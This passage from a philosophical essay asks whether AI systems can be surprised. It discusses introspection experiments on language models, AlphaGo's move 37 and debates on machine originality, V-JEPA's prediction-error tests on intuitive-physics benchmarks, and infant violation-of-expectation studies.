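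The visible text was identical in both versions, so the model can't have disowned the word only because "bread" is an odd response to a painting. Its answer depended partly on whether its earlier state matched the word. This resembles the awareness of contrast in Davidson's second step, where someone compares what they had in mind with what they find. But the model was comparing an intention, or something like one, with its own output, and nothing it had taken to be true of the world turned out to be false.

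The success rates are low, and follow-up studies give further reasons for caution. Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha (2025) got the same 20 per cent with a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for instance by asking a multiple-choice question about which concept had been planted. Yet the model could sort plantings into four levels of strength with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that open models can detect that something is off but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common words like "apple". This looks more like being startled, in Davidson's sense, than being surprised.

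A better test of Davidson's standard would start with a belief about the world. Researchers could let a model work out where an object is, then show it that the object is somewhere else and ask what it had expected. They could then alter the model's earlier internal state while keeping the text the same. If the model's report changed to match, the report would depend on what the model had represented and not just on the transcript. That result would satisfy Davidson's first two steps on a functional reading. He would still ask whether the model's words meant anything, and a typed conversation would not convince him that they did.

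### Did move 37 originate anything?

The debate about machines and surprise began with whether machines could surprise people. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing restated her objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated too hastily.

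Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that Turing changed the subject. A rainbow can surprise someone without trying to originate anything, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows her. Delacroix calls a surprise *trivial* if it comes only from our limited ability to store and process data, and non-trivial if it makes us reconsider how we understand ourselves or something around us. She calls it *co-produced* if someone's effort to be original helped to cause it. Together the two distinctions give four kinds:

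| | No effort at originality | Effort at originality |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | A sum contradicts a hasty estimate | A friend's new pun |
| **Non-trivial** | Move 37 | A painting that changes how someone sees her street |

Move 37 made Go experts question assumptions most of them shared, so Delacroix counts the surprise as non-trivial. But she says the move itself "did not 'originate' anything" and that the experts originated something by recognising what it called into question. They could have dismissed it as one more new move.

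Turing would probably have disagreed. In a 1951 broadcast he said that if a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. AlphaGo meets this condition. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying they had no idea what moves it would come up with.

Delacroix points out that move 37 was merely one of the many moves that the rules of Go allow, but the same is true of Lee's move 78 and every other brilliant move in the game's history. Her stronger reason is that nobody has originated anything unless it has a future, for instance by starting a new practice. AlphaGo does well by this standard. Google DeepMind (2017) describes players of all levels trying out new moves and strategies after the match, and quotes the professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move is impossible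 any more. The company has an interest in this story, but the players' own words support it.

Delacroix's strongest reason is that originating something takes effort, because one has to interpret what other people expect and challenge it in a way they can still understand. AlphaGo's policy network did model what people expect, but the search used it to decide where to look first, not to challenge anyone. So Delacroix is right that AlphaGo made no such effort. It is less clear that Lee did. He said after game four that he had played the wedge, move 78, because he could see no other move, which sounds more like searching for a way out of trouble than addressing an audience. If the move still counts as original because of the life of play and study behind it, the effort belongs more to Lee's career than to the move. And the experts' reinterpretation of move 37 succeeded because the move was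 good, which AlphaGo had found out before they did.

Delacroix ends by reversing Turing's question and asking whether computers can be surprised by *us*, in a way that is both non-trivial and co-produced. Engineers have a practical version of this problem. A program that has counted 500 heads and 500 tails estimates the chance of heads at 0.5. If somebody swaps in a two-headed coin and it lands heads ten times, the estimate only rises to 510/1,010, or about 0.505. Some learning algorithms therefore give extra weight to unexpected data, and others look for situations that will change their estimates most. Delacroix doesn't object to this as engineering, but she does object when researchers offer it as a model of human learning, because people don't only try to reduce their errors. They also play, and sometimes set out to change the norms that made others' behaviour predictable.

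Move 78 was at most a trivial surprise for AlphaGo in Delacroix's sense, because it changed the program's estimate for one game but none of its assumptions about Go. Chatbots offer a more promising case than anything Delacroix could test in 2021. A user can invent a metaphor or an objection that nobody has written down, and the model may then reinterpret the earlier conversation, withdraw a claim and approach the remaining questions differently. This is a larger reorganisation than changing one number, and a study like Lindsey's could examine how much of it takes place in the model's internal states. But if the model's weights are fixed and it saves no notes, the next conversation starts as if the user had never made the objection, whereas professionals who saw move 37 were still changing the way they played a year later.

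## A video model shown impossible events: is prediction error surprise?

Babies can't say what they expected, so psychologists infer surprise from the babies' behavior. AI researchers have borrowed this method to test whether networks trained on video have any grasp of everyday physics, and they often call the number they measure "surprise".

### How long a baby looks

In the *violation-of-expectation* method, an experimenter shows an infant two matched scenes, one of which contains something impossible. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, the experimenter concludes that the infant expected something else.

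Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a well-known example in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth in a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it swung all the way, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though that movement had already bored them. A control experiment, with the box next to the screen, supported the conclusion that they had expected the hidden box to stop it.

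In *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events*, infants took part over Zoom. They watched each event unfold normally twice, then saw a possible and an impossible ending. The video froze on each ending for 10 seconds while the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the screen. Most studies measure looking for 30 to 60 seconds, but this one used a shorter time because infants at home are easily distracted.

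*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a continuing dispute among psychologists about what longer looking means. Infants may have expectations about how objects behave, or they may only be reacting to features of the display. For example, a full swing contains more movement than one that stops early, and infants may simply like watching movement. Even if they notice that something is wrong, longer looking could reflect the noticing itself or a wish to find out what happened.

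### Predicting an encoding

V-JEPA, a network from Meta, learns from ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials and clips of people playing basketball. The training works like this:

1. The training program takes a clip of 16 frames lasting about three seconds, divides it into small patches and hides large areas of the picture.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers.
3. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip.
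4. A predictor uses the first encoder's lists to estimate the second encoder's lists for the hidden areas.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimates more accurate. The second encoder's weights slowly follow the first's.

V-JEPA never has to fill in the missing pixels, so its encoder can learn to leave out details nobody can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will flutter. But the encoder could also leave out everything, giving every clip the same list of numbers, which would make all its predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the slowly changing second encoder helps prevent it.

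In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA the infants' test without further training. They encoded the first few frames of a stretch of video, had the network predict the encodings of the next frames, and measured how far the predictions were from the actual encodings. Suppose the prediction for one patch is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the actual encoding is (0.1, 0.2, 0.5). The differences are 0.8, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The researchers repeated this along the whole video and averaged the results. They classified the video with the higher average in each matched pair as the impossible one, so guessing would be right half the time.

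Garrido and colleagues call this average the model's surprise, but in the terms used so far it is a prediction error. It isn't a surprisal either, because V-JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to what might happen next.

### What V-JEPA noticed

V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects vanish, jump or change shape. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more kinds of impossible event, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects.

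The other three models in the comparison did little better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 learns from video in a similar way but predicts pixels. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro are language models that also accept video, so the researchers asked them which of the two videos broke the laws of physics. Gemini did not choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, for instance answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

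Comparing V-JEPA with untrained networks matters for the same reason it did with the probes on Othello-GPT. Some pairs contain clues unrelated to physics, and networks with random weights got 58 per cent on GRASP's videos about support, in which objects should fall when nothing holds them up. A smaller version of V-JEPA got 98 per cent. On IntPhys's videos about object permanence, in which objects should continue to exist when out of sight, it averaged 86 per cent, against 51 per cent for untrained networks.

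The smaller version showed no significant gain over untrained networks on GRASP's videos about colour constancy, solidity or collision. So it didn't reliably detect when a ball changed colour, one object passed through another, or an object stayed still after being hit. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network receives too few frames per second to follow them. It also showed no gain on gravity or solidity in InfLevel, but that test was hardly fair, because each video makes sense only after an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's memory doesn't extend that far back.

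Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics by predicting encodings, without any built-in knowledge of objects. Their networks scored above 70 per cent even when trained on 128 hours of unique video. This is good evidence that a learner can do well on IntPhys without starting with special machinery for objects. Whether doing well on IntPhys amounts to understanding depends on what causes the prediction error, and two details give reason for caution.

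The effect is small. In the videos about object permanence, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The network's predictions are always somewhat wrong, and an object that vanishes makes them about 1 per cent worse. A difference this small can still be meaningful if it nearly always goes in the same direction, as it did on IntPhys.

Possible events also raise the error. When a ball rolls into view from outside the picture, the error jumps because nothing in the earlier frames pointed to a ball. Garrido and colleagues reduced such jumps on IntPhys by calculating the error with several lengths of context and keeping the smallest error. Matched pairs also help, since the same ball rolls into view in both videos and the two jumps mostly cancel out. A person may also be surprised when the ball rolls in, but won't think it broke a law of nature. For the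 model, the distinction between an unforeseen event and an impossible one comes partly from the design of the test.

### Four videos of a ball and a brick

In June 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, published a harder test, with realistic scenery, shadows and often a moving camera. They built it from sets of four videos. In one set a silver ball rolls down a path, which may or may not have a brick in it, and the ball either goes straight on or changes course:

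| | Ball goes straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | impossible | possible |
| No brick | possible | impossible |

A model whose error was always higher when a ball changes course would be right without the brick and wrong with it, so it would score 50 per cent. To do better, it has to connect the ball's path with the brick. (The original IntPhys also used sets of four, but with much simpler scenes.)

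These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The scores on the main set make the models look better than they are, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. People also had a harder task than the models, since they had to judge each video separately. When the researchers used prediction errors to judge videos one at a time, the results were even closer to chance. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from the table how well later ones would do.

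The table also weakens the case for V-JEPA's method. Cosmos, a model built to generate video, scored 85 per cent on the original IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's score. This suggests that a model can do well on that test without predicting the kind of encoding V-JEPA uses.

Still, the low scores on IntPhys 2 don't show that V-JEPA lacks expectations about hidden objects. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in the earlier tests, and V-JEPA usually processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. If the last frame showing the ball is no longer in the context, the network can't predict that the ball will reappear, so its absence doesn't violate any prediction. Bordes and colleagues consider memory a notable cause of the drop in scores. A person who forgot the ball wouldn't be surprised by its absence either, though people rarely forget a ball within ten seconds.

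The training data could also be the problem, since internet videos differ from what a baby sees. For *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of head-camera video from three young children. The network scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. The three other video models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, scored between 52 and 54 per cent.

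Su and colleagues also plotted the error frame by frame for two pairs of videos, one that all their V-JEPA models got right and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curve for the impossible video looked much like the curve for the possible one. They conclude that choosing the video with the higher average error is very sensitive to noise. Two pairs is a small sample, and the small difference on IntPhys was clearly more than noise. But when a model is right only 52 per cent of the time, even its correct answers probably have little to do with the impossible event.

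### Error in the wrong place

Xu and Cai (2026) tested this doubt in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. For each pair of videos, they marked when the two start to differ and in which patches of the picture the relevant object differs. They then calculated the error over the whole picture and over the marked patches alone.

An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A V-JEPA network divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. Suppose the violation takes up six of them. The numbers below are the error for the impossible video minus the error for the possible one, so a positive number counts as a correct answer.

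| | Each of the 6 marked patches | Each of the other 190 patches | Average of all 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only in the marked patches | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.008 |
| Correct only over the whole picture | −0.03 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

In the first row, the network's error is higher where the ball vanished, but small differences in the background outweigh that increase. In the second row, the network counts as detecting an impossible event even though its error at the event itself was lower than in the possible video.

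Xu and Cai found real pairs of both kinds. They trained a network on video from head cameras that infants and young children had worn, and examined an early stage of its training with 150 pairs from a set called Physical Concepts:

| | Right in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The two methods therefore disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. That figure needs caution because this network got fewer than half the pairs right by either method, 66 over the whole picture and 71 in the marked patches. By the end of training the two methods agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but they had agreed just as often before training began, and the network's accuracy on this set was still near 50 per cent. Agreement includes the pairs that both methods get wrong, so it is little evidence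 that a network has learned any physics.

A more important result comes from the V-JEPA network that Su and colleagues trained on video from children's head cameras. On the videos about continuity, in which objects shouldn't jump from place to place, the network was right about 80 per cent of the time when its error was measured over the whole picture, but only 54 per cent of the time when it was measured in the marked patches. From the first score alone, a reader might conclude that the network expected objects to move continuously, but its error in the relevant place didn't support that conclusion. Measuring locally doesn't always lower the score. On the same videos, the large V-JEPA network's score rose from about 68 to 73 per cent.

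In one pair of videos from IntPhys, three of the four networks had a higher error at the marked place in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, but haven't tested, that this happened because only the possible video had a moving object there. A moving ball is harder to predict exactly than an empty floor, so when a ball vanishes, the prediction error there may fall even though the event is impossible.

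A high error counts as surprise at the vanished ball only if the ball's absence caused it, and the error's location is only a clue to its cause. The error could be high at a patch of bare floor because the network predicted a ball there or because it predicted a differently lit floor. Researchers could distinguish these by training a decoder to turn the predicted encoding back into a picture. A picture showing a ball where the real frame showed floor would be much better evidence that the network had wrongly represented the ball as still there.

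### A change of colour and a jump

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used a different method to study what the prediction error responds to. LeWorldModel, a small relative of V-JEPA, predicts the encoding of the next frame from the current one and also from an agent's action, such as pushing a block. The researchers tested it in three simulated settings: a dot moving between two rooms, an agent pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm handling a cube.

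In each of three settings, Maes and colleagues recorded an ordinary sequence and made two altered versions. In one, an object suddenly changed colour halfway through. In the other, one or more objects jumped to a random position. The jump raised LeWorldModel's prediction error significantly in all three settings, while the colour change had a weaker effect that wasn't significant. Two rival models reacted to both kinds of change in the first two settings and to neither consistently in the third. Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physics than to appearance.

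That describes the numbers fairly, but it treats a colour change as only a difference in appearance. Garrido and colleagues treat it as a violation of physics, since ordinary objects don't change colour by themselves. So little or no response to an impossible colour change is counted against V-JEPA but in favour of LeWorldModel.

LeWorldModel may also fail to respond to a colour change because its encoder doesn't record colour. If a dot is red in every training video, recording its colour brings no benefit in training, and a change that the encoding leaves out can't produce an error. The model would then be missing the change altogether, rather than registering it and treating it as unimportant. Young infants may have a similar gap. Teresa Wilcox (1999) found that by four and a half months, infants use shape to tell whether one or two objects have passed behind a screen, but they don't use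 colour until about eleven and a half months.

### What would the error have to do?

If a video model's error did come from the missing ball, the model would have predicted one thing and received another, which is an important part of being surprised. But when V-JEPA takes these tests, its weights are fixed and it cannot choose where to look. The researchers' software calculates the error from the model's outputs, and removing that calculation would not change how the network runs.

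Surprise changes what people do. Someone who sees a ball roll behind a sofa and not come out the other side will usually look behind the sofa. If the ball isn't there, she may feel for a hole in the floor or ask her brother what he did with it, and the next time she will watch the sofa more closely. For a machine's prediction error to play a similar role, it would have to make the machine check what went wrong, and the result would have to change what the machine expects or does.

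LeWorldModel does act on new information. To move a block to a target, it starts with 300 possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and improves on the best ones until it has a plan. After carrying out the plan, it takes in a new frame and plans again. If someone moved the block in the meantime, the next plan would start from the new position. But it takes in new frames on a fixed schedule, and the size of its prediction error doesn't affect when or where it looks. Its weights don't change while it plans, either. It would therefore respond to a block that jumped by itself in the same way as to one that the agent had pushed too far.

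Some older systems do use their prediction errors to decide what to do. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained agents to explore video games by rewarding them whenever they failed to predict the results of their own actions. The agents learned to seek out unfamiliar parts of the game, so prediction error changed their behaviour as well as their weights. But when Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018), who included Pathak, put a television in a maze and let an agent switch it to random channels, the agent learned to reach its goal much more slowly, because each new channel was unpredictable and therefore rewarding. A reward based on Bayesian surprise would avoid this problem in principle. Using errors to guide behaviour is closer to surprise than anything V-JEPA does in the tests, but these agents seek unpredictable things in general rather than checking a particular expectation.

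A current system can sometimes do something more like checking. In one of the rooms with altered physics, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test so that it could time the restarting ball. It chose the right thing to look at again, and it revised what it took to be true.

Researchers can measure V-JEPA's prediction error exactly, but nothing the network does depends on it. Astra does change its plans, but researchers don't know whether a failed prediction inside the model was responsible. It may have compared the ball's movement with an earlier prediction, or it may have followed a pattern from its training text, in which scientists who see something odd measure it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by finding the internal signal that corresponds to the failed prediction and suppressing it. If Astra then carried on with its original plan, the signal would serve some of the functions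 that surprise serves in people. Davidson would still want to know whether Astra was aware of having believed something false.

### Are infants surprised?

Longer looking shouldn't be enough to establish surprise in a baby if high error isn't enough in a network. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) showed six-month-olds an object until they lost interest. Some infants then saw a new object, which is possible, and in another condition the experimenters secretly switched the object for a different one. Looking time rose in both cases, so it didn't distinguish something new from something that shouldn't have happened. V-JEPA's prediction error has the same problem when a ball rolls into view.

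Dunn and Bremner also measured *social looking*, which means looking at other people during the test. Infants did this more after the secret switch than after the new object. That supports the idea that they noticed something odd, since it makes sense to turn to another person when you don't understand what has happened.

Averaging can mislead in infant research too. Xu and Cai cite a study by Henny Yeung and colleagues (2016), in which where infants looked revealed a sensitivity to unexpected events that their total looking time had hidden. Changes in pupil size over time can also show reactions that disappear in an average. But *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports no clear sign in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds that they react to violations of expectation in general.

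*Expecting the Unexpected* makes it harder to explain infants' longer looking by the display alone. Infants normally look longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one. In this study, they first saw an experimenter react with or without surprise, and the experimenter's surprise reduced or even reversed this preference. A liking for certain shapes or movements wouldn't easily explain why an adult's reaction mattered so much. The infants seem to have used the reaction to work out what had probably happened. But some of the effects were small, the results depended on which reaction the infants saw first, and an adult's surprised face may have distracted them. The outcomes were also only unlikely, so the study doesn't show that infants revise their expectations after something impossible.

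The best evidence comes from what older infants do after seeing an impossible event. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed either to pass through a solid wall or to roll off a shelf and stay in the air. When the infants were then given the car to play with, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Longer looking could be a response to anything unusual, but banging and dropping each fit the specific event the infants had seen. They seem to have been checking whether the car was solid, or whether it would fall.

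A five-month-old watching a drawbridge can't do much of this, so the case for her surprise is weaker. It rests on how long she looks, on the control experiments, and on the expectation that in half a year she will probably be banging toy cars. The expectation is relevant because the older infant's abilities must develop from something, but we can't infer from it how much of her later surprise is already there at five months.
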